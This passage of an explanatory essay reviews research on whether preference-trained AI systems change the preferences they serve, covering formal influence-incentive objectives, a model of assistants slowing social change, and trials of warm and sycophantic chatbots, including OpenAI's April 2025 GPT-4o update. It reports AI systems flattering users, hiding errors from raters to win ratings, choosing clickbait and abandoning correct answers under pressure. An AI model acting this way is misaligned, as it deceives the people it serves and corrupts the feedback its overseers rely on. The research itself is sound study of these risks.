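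Keeping horizons short can prevent some manipulation but encourage other kinds. If developers reward a system only for single conversations, it can't learn in training a form of manipulation that takes fifty. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone by ending before the resulting rewards arrive, as Bob's does at two steps. But some influence is rewarded immediately. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward now than an honest one, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that optimises only the next step's reward chooses clickbait every time because it ignores that later loss. One that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait, which was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

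Optimising over a longer period therefore encourages some kinds of harmful influence and discourages others. A meal planner that maximised tonight's score would serve the ribs. If it maximised the next ten years of scores, it might serve well-cooked lentils for a month because that would raise later scores, or it might narrow its user's tastes to four dishes it could always get right because that would be the easiest way to score highly.

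### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

If no horizon is safe, the objective may be the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which resemble ones other researchers have used or proposed. The columns on Bob show the result of applying each definition to him over a long run, again counting inaction as zero.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | If Bob starts unconvinced | If Bob starts convinced | Main weakness |
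| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Converts him | Keeps him convinced | Pays for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Keeps him convinced | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him convinced | Lock-in, and possible later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Shows the content once, then stops | Gives up on improving preferences; can still cause unwanted influence |
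| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Stops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Keeps him convinced | Clickbait, and weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | One set the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice | Someone must choose the set |
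| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Stops | Often permits only inaction |

There is a good reason to use final reward, because people can often judge an experience more accurately after it is over. But it gives the AI more reason to influence people than real-time reward does. Bob's initial objection no longer reduces the reward, since his later self judges the first exposure too, so showing him the content increases the reward even if there is only one step. The researchers think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can earn a good rating by flattering a rater or hiding an error from her. The resemblance is loose, though, and the researchers also list RLHF as an example of myopic reward, since raters usually judge one reply at a time.

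Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting a person's preferences develop as they would have done without the AI. But it does not reward the AI for helping someone improve beyond that, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapist. It can also still lead to unwanted influence. If Derek would have kept his ambition when left alone, then under this objective the AI should still turn him into an unhappy poet. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding the AI to alter the course of the person's preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

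ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows influence when every version of the person would accept it. ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.) Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach

ParetoUD selects a policy that passes this test and can't be improved by one θ's standards without becoming worse by another's. A tutor would pass if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after them. Any exposure is worse than none by Bob's unconvinced standards, so only inaction passes in his case. Every other objective in the table can select a policy that some version of the person would consider worse than never having had the AI.

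Privileged reward is the only option that lets designers aim directly at better preferences than the ones a person has. They might choose her informed preferences, or her preferences with the effect of cognitive biases removed. If they choose well, the AI behaves well most of the time, although Derek's case also applies here, since fulfilling the chosen preferences may lead someone to abandon them. To choose well, designers must decide in advance which preferences are reliable, and critics and defenders of preference matching disagree about that.

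The cautious objectives look better in the table than they would in many real cases, because Bob recovers as soon as the AI leaves him alone. Suppose convinced Bob stayed convinced when left alone, as someone may keep the tastes she acquired over fifteen years of family dinners. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward would then both favour showing him conspiracy content indefinitely, since it would satisfy the preferences he would have had without the AI. Under ParetoUD, the AI could free him only by means that his convinced self didn't mind. These objectives treat whatever would happen without the AI as natural, but for the meal planner's user, that includes the shop that sold mostly sweets. They can stop an AI from distorting someone's preferences but do little about preferences that are already distorted.

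The examples prove that each of the eight objectives fails somewhere, but they don't rule out a ninth that never fails. Carroll and colleagues also assume that they know every reward function the person could have and how actions change it, which no real system does. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. A more important limitation here is that their framework can't state a second-order preference directly. Bob might want above all not to become someone who enjoys conspiracy theories, but the model can represent that only through the scores he gives to particular exposures. If it could record his view of the change itself, some cases that now look ambiguous might have an answer.

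The researchers' conclusion is fairly hopeful. People help friends and children whose preferences are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose evaluation counts. An AI might be able to do the same, though its developers would have to make contestable decisions about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### From one person to a society

Lock-in could matter more if it affected millions of people at once, because they also influence one another and the institutions around them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. They represent a person's values as a point in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for those of a smaller community. Each person's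 values V and her assistant's estimate of them M change at every step:

V(t+1) = V + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(N − V) + noise

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M + λV

E is the set of values best suited to current conditions. It may drift slowly, as when a population ages, or jump, as when a new technology suddenly changes how people live. N is the average of the values held by the person's neighbours in a social network. The other symbols are strengths:

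| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | How strongly the assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of her values | 0.1 |
| λ | How fast the assistant updates that estimate | 0.1 |
| w_learn | How fast people adapt to conditions from their own experience | 0.05 |
| w_soc | How strongly neighbours pull one another | 0.05 |

The term "alignment strength" for α can mislead, because α measures influence on the user. An assistant could estimate her values perfectly even if α were zero. Because M is a running average of what she valued in the past, a positive α pulls her back towards her past values whenever her values are changing.

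In the model, people do well when their values, V, are close to E. They sometimes act for themselves and sometimes delegate to the assistant, which acts on M. They delegate less as the gap between V and M grows.

If conditions drift at a constant speed v in one direction, the equations have an exact solution, in which the user's values trail behind E by

v · (α + λ) / (λ · w_learn)

The table gives this lag as the number of steps by which she is behind.

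| Case | Lag in steps |
| --- | --- |
| No pull from the assistant (α = 0) | 20 |
| Default settings | 40 |
| Strong pull (α = 0.5) | 120 |
| Strong pull, fast updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 40 |
| Default settings, but half of what she learns about the world comes through the assistant | 90 |

The last row uses an extension in which the assistant also filters information. As a result, the user is partly learning about her own past values while she believes she is learning about the world.

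The researchers use this solution to prove that, under constant drift, a stronger pull always makes the total error larger. The proof is sound for the equations, but the result is close to an assumption because the assistant carries out delegated tasks equally well whatever α is, so the pull has no benefit in the model to offset the error it adds. The added error is also small at the default settings. On a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, the formulas give about 0.993 with no pull, 0.980 with the default pull, and 0.87 with a pull five times as strong as the default.

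The gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them depends on the speed of drift and on λ, but not on α. The user therefore sees the same small gap however far the assistant holds her back, and has no more reason to stop using the assistant. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, she keeps delegating with a probability of about 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant could make the trap worse by making the gap look smaller than it is.

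### Sudden change, and institutions that respond

The evidence on sudden changes comes mainly from simulations, most of them with 1,000 people. After a jump in E, recovery took longer the stronger the pull, and it slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. One run included an extreme jump after 30 steps. People whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) soon adapted, while those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using them. The paper describes this second population as trapped in a persistent state, but the run ended after 150 steps, and another theorem in the paper proves that such disturbances always die away eventually. If the run used the default values for everything else, the equations imply that the remaining distance halves roughly every 32 steps under the weak pull and every 89 under the strong one, compared with 14 without an assistant.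 The strong pull therefore causes a long delay, which can still do a lot of harm if conditions jump again before people have caught up.

Another theorem shows that when neighbours influence one another very strongly, everyone ends up with the same average values, even communities whose circumstances call for different ones. In a simplified version, if two groups are best suited to +1 and −1 on some scale, and each influences the other as strongly as its own experience does, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓, which suits neither. Assistants don't affect this result, because when the world isn't changing, they catch up with their users' values and stop influencing them. But if a company trained all its assistants on one fixed set of values, they would permanently pull users towards those values, and the two groups would move even closer together.

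The extension most relevant to the objection lets people change their conditions as well as adapt to them. Institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside forces such as technology push them at a speed v_exo. The society as a whole then changes at the speed

v_exo / (1 + (κ / w_learn)(1 + α / λ))

Suppose institutions respond to people as fast as people respond to conditions, so that κ equals w_learn. Society then moves at half the speed of the outside forces if assistants exert no pull, a third with the default pull, and a seventh with the strong pull. People slow the change in their institutions, which then give people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, and it is the closest this literature comes to a mathematical version of the claim that preference-matching AI helps keep an environment in place.

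But the model has a serious limitation as support for that claim, because it treats adapting to one's surroundings as success. If the town with the daily market replaced it with a supermarket selling mostly ready meals, E would move towards a taste for ready meals, and the model would count residents who acquired that taste as well adapted. An assistant that helped someone keep her liking for fresh food would count as hindering her adaptation. A critic of preference matching would reverse both judgements. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish healthy from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people if, say, a society began to abandon human rights.

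Their remedy depends on the same assumption. They propose that assistants should pull less when a user is far from E and update their estimates of her faster. In simulations, this let people adapt to a sudden change. But an assistant could do this only if it knew which values suited current conditions, and the researchers accept that in practice it would need some indirect signal.

The values in the tables are also assumptions, since nobody has estimated α for an actual assistant. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions, but a chatbot that argues for a new view isn't pulling people towards their past values. So it remains a conjecture that personal assistants will hold a real society back. To test it, researchers would have to measure the quantities in the equations: the strength of the pull, how quickly assistants update, and how far institutions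 respond to what people value.

### Advice that fits a corrupt system

Kazeev and Phan consider a society where the prevailing conditions are the problem. Someone who adapts to a corrupt system by using a family connection in government would do well in the social-norms model, because his behaviour suits his surroundings. They argue that an AI adapted to users in such a society would face pressure to help with informal payments, jobs for relatives and the selective enforcement of rules, and so to automate the practices that sustain the system.

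Kazeev and Phan argue that values and institutions support each other. As evidence, they point out that reforms imposed by governments often fail to change how people behave. A new law may forbid officials to take bribes, but bribery returns if citizens still expect to pay and officials still expect to be paid. An AI that fluently explained how things are really done could strengthen those expectations just when the reform's success depended on weakening them. Besides the research on the slave trades, they cite a study of Italian cities, which found that those that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have more civic trust and cooperation today, even after centuries of changing regimes.

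They cite several surveys to support the claim that such values are widespread. Like most of the answers about *wasta*, their other figures measure beliefs and behaviour.

| Survey | Finding | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency International, 2019 | 39% in Palestine and 25% in Jordan used connections to obtain public services, compared with 54% in Lebanon | Behaviour |
| Eurobarometer, 2023 | 68% in the EU agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services | Belief |
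| Eurobarometer, 2023 | 53% in the EU agree that political connections are the only way to succeed in business | Belief |

The European figures show that the problem isn't confined to poor or authoritarian countries. But a Belgian who thinks connections are the easiest way to get a permit may be furious that they are. An AI that learned from his beliefs or behaviour might help him find a connection, while one that learned what kind of country he wants to live in might not. He may be like the students who used Instagram but wished nobody did.

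Kazeev and Phan wrote a position paper and did not test or model an assistant in a corrupt system. Their claim that matching people's preferences there would entrench the system is a conjecture based on historical studies and economists' accounts of how expectations sustain institutions. They defend it well against the view of some economists that a country's fortunes depend mainly on geography or the spread of ideas and less on its institutions. Their argument requires only that bad values help maintain bad conditions, whatever first caused those conditions.

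They go too far, though, in concluding that encoding a failing society's preferences guarantees that it will go on failing. Values are only one of several things that sustain the failure. As they acknowledge, rulers who profit from corruption have coercive tools that no AI can block, and those rulers might keep the system going whatever AI assistants advised. A forceful enough reform might also succeed despite bad advice. How much the AI contributes depends on how much the system relies on ordinary people's expectations, which nobody has measured.

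Matching preferences could also work against corruption. Most people who ask a cousin at the ministry for help do so only because they want a permit. An assistant that knew the official procedure, filled in the forms correctly and met every deadline might get them the permit without the cousin. If this worked for enough people, they would have less need for connections, even though the assistant had only given them what they wanted. But where officials ignore every application that comes without a bribe, better paperwork would change nothing, and an assistant that matched its user's preferences would help the user pay.

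## Do chatbots change the preferences they are trained to satisfy?

Mathematical models of influence incentives describe what an AI could do to someone's preferences under assumed conditions. Researchers have since begun to measure chatbots' effects on real people by randomly assigning participants to different chatbots and tracking them for up to four weeks. None of the main studies followed up with regular users after the conversations ended, so they can show that a preference had changed by the last day but not that the change lasted.

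### Choosing whom to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do so again. In two short experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers gave human and AI listeners the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

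After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. Much of this gap seems to come from people finding that a stranger was better company than they had feared. The paper's counts imply that about 68% of those who talked to an AI and 62% of those who talked to a person had wanted an AI beforehand. The share choosing AI therefore rose by only two or three points after a conversation with an AI, but fell by about 17 after a conversation with a person. These differences are approximate because the question was worded slightly differently before and after the conversation.

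The experiments also show that people's existing preferences can affect their ratings. People rated the AI above the human listeners only if they had asked for an AI. The researchers also had a language model score the transcripts, and it gave the AI's replies equal scores for empathy whether or not people had wanted an AI. A company that collected ratings from people who like confiding in chatbots would therefore get higher scores for the same replies.

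Participants made their second choice minutes after the conversation, so the shift may have been temporary. Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

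| Daily conversations | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who discussed impersonal topics used ChatGPT just as regularly but hardly changed their answers, so the change came from the personal conversations and not from daily use alone. Participants were also more likely to choose a chatbot at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. This is only a correlation, since people who already liked confiding in it may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

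This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change a preference over weeks, because people answered the same question with the same options before and after. But the researchers did not record whom people actually confided in. They also excluded many of the 2,539 people they enrolled for missing conversations or surveys, so the results describe people who kept up the routine. Among those who had discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for a month, 72% still chose a human.

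### Warmth in measured doses

People can also keep wanting a chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other it was formal and distant.

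Written instructions would have been an unreliable way to do this, because a user can override them by asking the chatbot to be friendlier. The researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector v is another list of numbers, which the researchers added to the activations h at one layer:

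h → h + λv

The researchers trained v so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. They created versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative λ). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. So about half of the decline came from people tiring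 of warmth, and the other half from people coming to like the cold versions more. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

This matters for training because developers usually collect preferences after a single reply or a short conversation, when the advantage of warmth is greatest. Suppose a company is choosing between a warm chatbot and a cold but more accurate one, and users consistently value the extra accuracy at seven points on the same scale. The warm chatbot would be rated four points higher in the first session, but the accurate one would be rated three points higher by the twentieth. If the company relied on first-session ratings, it would choose the chatbot that users would like less after a month, even though it had correctly measured what they liked on the first day.

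The seven points in the example are invented, and the trial supports a narrower conclusion. The warm version still received higher ratings after four weeks, so using later ratings would have reduced the preference for warmth without reversing it. Each participant used only one version, whereas raters in RLHF usually compare two replies side by side, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

Wanting did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions were about six points sadder on average, and sadness increased over the month in every group. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, users of the warm versions also rated themselves about six points more likely than users of the cold versions to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting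 for their answers at the start. Part of this difference may be due to cold chatbots putting people off.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had gone up or down, and found that 23% came to want it more but like it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will follow this pattern. Some participants would fit the pattern by chance because people's answers vary from week to week, so the comparison between warm and cold chatbots is more informative than the 23% figure.

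People liked a moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers scored 100 other models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 scored λ = 0.28, closer to the most appealing level of warmth than to a neutral manner.

In the trial, then, participants' liking partly faded, but their desire lasted at least until the final day. Warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, and letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations did not make it more engaging. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had a single session with a warm or cold version, and a month later the two groups did not differ in how likely they were to seek AI companionship. This gives some reason to doubt that the five-minute conversations in the other experiments had lasting effects,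 although those experiments compared an AI with a person.

### Agreement, and how it affects other relationships

Warmth and sycophancy tend to go together. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5 in preliminary tests, the model's score on a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with users but kept its tone the same. They assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to have no conversations. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support might do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

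Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to ask the chatbot for advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. People generally favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and stayed about the same for as long as people used the chatbots. That looks more like an immediate liking for an agreeable adviser than a taste that grows with exposure.

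Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one). This measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The two groups didn't differ in how much time they spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or their intellectual humility (willingness to admit that one might be wrong). Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by the AI, which may have made their friends seem less understanding by comparison.

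The title's claim about effort comes from a separate experiment with 592 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected someone close to them would take slightly more effort to understand their situation, and they felt less need to discuss it further. The researchers did not check whether those later conversations took place or how they went.

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people exchange a few messages with each of the three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often called its advice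 objective.

This result shows only that many people like an agreeable chatbot when they first use one. Results from the two longer trials conflict on whether the appeal fades. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their chatbots as the weeks went by, whereas users of both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots in the three-week study came to feel more understood. The trials used different models and topics, either of which might explain the conflict.

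### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic chatbot after users had approved of it in tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

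Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its results on standard evaluations also looked good, but OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and released it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, said the model called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which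 took about a day.

In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when users like the model in tests.

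This is a clear case of people approving of something that may not have served them. It isn't evidence that a chatbot changed what they wanted, because the update was fully available for only a few days and OpenAI published nothing about users' preferences afterwards. The explanation is the company's own early assessment, and it released no figures on how strongly test users favoured the new version or how much the thumbs-up signal contributed compared with the other changes.

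### Does training on preferences make models sycophantic?

Researchers had described sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants on four tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to an error on 98% of the questions where the user challenged it. The assistants also leaned towards answers that the user suggested, and repeated the user's mistakes about who had written a poem.

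Sharma and colleagues suspected that sycophancy came partly from the raters. In 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data, whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether the rater preferred it. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. As the researchers selected replies more strongly for a high reward model score, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

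Agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do, so newer work tries to count only the cases where it isn't. If the meal planner's user says she enjoys glazed ribs, the assistant should accept that, but it should correct her if she says the glaze contains no sugar. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to three collections of human preferences. They calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

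| Collection | Who chose between the replies | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it. This weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral views, whereas the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that didn't. Training on the visitors' votes would therefore reward bad moral advice, while training on the annotators' choices would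 mildly discourage it. The collections also differ in their instructions and conversations, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the results.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers had published a version from every stage. Between pre-training and preference training, developers usually have a model imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After this step, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased their sycophancy scores in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered them or left them unchanged in the other five.

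If this holds for larger models, preference data is a smaller part of the problem than critics of RLHF have assumed. Preference data could still have an indirect influence, because developers often get example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and those models may have learned from earlier preference data to agree with people. The GPT-4o update also suggests that a company can make a model noticeably more sycophantic late in training by changing how much user approval counts.

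Current models still agree with people a great deal. Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no special instructions, with instructions to be accurate, and with instructions to be sycophantic. They measured how often it sided with the user on questions from a survey about language technology, and how often it answered factual questions correctly when a user kept pushing for a different answer.

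| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritise accuracy | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one. Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with people most of the time, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validating language from their neutral version. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the finding that most people choose a sycophantic chatbot. Making a chatbot agree more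 than the ordinary version does may gain a company little approval.

The version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary one to become less confident. Naveed and Fain found a difference in what people liked but no sign that their beliefs about policy changed, though each conversation was short.

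Giving a model more information about a user also tends to make it agree with her more. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The profiles and questions were artificial, but the result is a problem for preference matching, which requires information about the user. The meal planner needs a record of what its user likes, and that record could make it more likely to agree with her mistakes about food.

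### Changes that may be for the better

Some of these shifts look like people learning about an option they had misjudged. In short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human listener came to expect as much support from an AI as those who had asked for an AI. If a preference for AI is based on such experience, it is better informed than the preference it replaced. It may also be useful to people who have no friend available late at night or can't afford a therapist.

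The null results on loneliness, depression and time spent with other people also count against the more alarming interpretations. Evidence of a lasting benefit is harder to find. Kirk and colleagues report that warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. People who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for four weeks ended up with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics with one.

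The most promising change may be that users of the cold chatbots found them more engaging as the weeks went by. If cold chatbots are also less likely to flatter people, these users were growing to like something that might serve them better. A company that relied on first impressions would probably never have offered it to them.

People can be wrong about human listeners as well. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected, by more than a point on the same scale, and many became willing to confide in a person next time. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users who bring it emotional problems to talk to other people too. Someone who confides in an AI only because she expects people to judge her might change her mind after one conversation with a person.

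## How can a distorted preference be told from one that is merely different?

Every preference has causes, as Hayek pointed out, so critics of preference matching need a test that separates distorted preferences from the rest. For example, people who confided in ChatGPT for a month became more willing to choose a chatbot as a confidant. That change alone doesn't show whether they had found a good listener or formed a bad habit. Preferences from childhood raise the same difficulty.

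Philosophers have proposed several tests, and three cases help compare them. The meal planner's user grew up on sweet, salty food and still gives glazed ribs a nine. A wife believes she should obey her husband and tells her assistant to arrange her days around his wishes. A man who has used a wheelchair since an accident in his twenties says he is happy and wouldn't go back, while strangers tell him how sorry they are. An assistant that simply matched preferences would treat all three alike.

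### Did the preference form behind the person's back?

Elster thought the fox's change of mind about the grapes damaged his autonomy, roughly his control over his own desires. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster never managed to define autonomy. Elster treated it as whatever remains once we set aside the desires that certain faulty mechanisms produce. This is circular, because we would need to know what autonomy is before saying which mechanisms are faulty.

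Elster also had to distinguish the fox from someone who openly decides to want what she can get, which he called character planning. Colburn finds three ways of making this distinction in Elster's work and rejects them all. Calling the fox's change "purely causal" doesn't distinguish it, because deliberate changes have causes too. Calling it unconscious doesn't work either, because people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this makes their wish for dinner or bed suspect.

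The remaining proposal is that in character planning, a person's second-order preferences shape her ordinary ones. Colburn objects with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that closely resembles the case of the obedient wife. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If second-order preferences always took priority, an assistant should help her stop minding the dishes. Friedman suggests that she might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and questioned her wish to be obedient. This is a problem for any AI that treats second-order preferences as the user's real ones, since upbringing can produce those as well.

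Colburn proposes a different test, based on what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns about the adverts will either find other reasons to want ice cream or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

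A cause is not covert merely because the person hasn't thought about it. A geneticist may never have considered why she chose cancer research over the piano, but she could explain the choice if asked.

The meal planner's user probably passes this test. She can know that she loves ribs because her family ate them every Sunday, and still love them. She would fail if she had told herself that vegetables are tasteless only because her family couldn't get any. The man in the wheelchair passes if he remembers being miserable, working out what he could still do, and coming to value it. The wife passes if she obeys because divorced women in her town end up destitute, and she knows that this is her reason. She fails if she thinks women are naturally suited to obedience only because no other life was open to her, since the real explanation for her belief is then covert.

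So on this account, the taste that the objection to preference matching began with counts as autonomous, regardless of how much sugar produced it.

It is also unclear how much covert influence matters for a person's good. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposes that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. But suppose a canteen used subliminal messages to make a man fond of vegetables, and he enjoyed them for the rest of his life. Satisfying that preference would still seem to make his life go better. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with covertly influenced preferences. A person can also understand exactly why she wants something and still be worse off for getting it.

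### Is the preference for the wrong thing?

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains that Nussbaum thinks a change in preferences is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what she shouldn't. How the change happened matters much less to her. For example, an adult may have stopped dreaming of being the best opera singer in the world without ever noticing, and losing that dream is often a good thing.

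She supports this with the example of educational videos from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which made women more aware of their options. We consider this progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence. If the videos had taught women to stay hidden in the house all day, we wouldn't say that their preferences had improved, even if the women had thought carefully about it.

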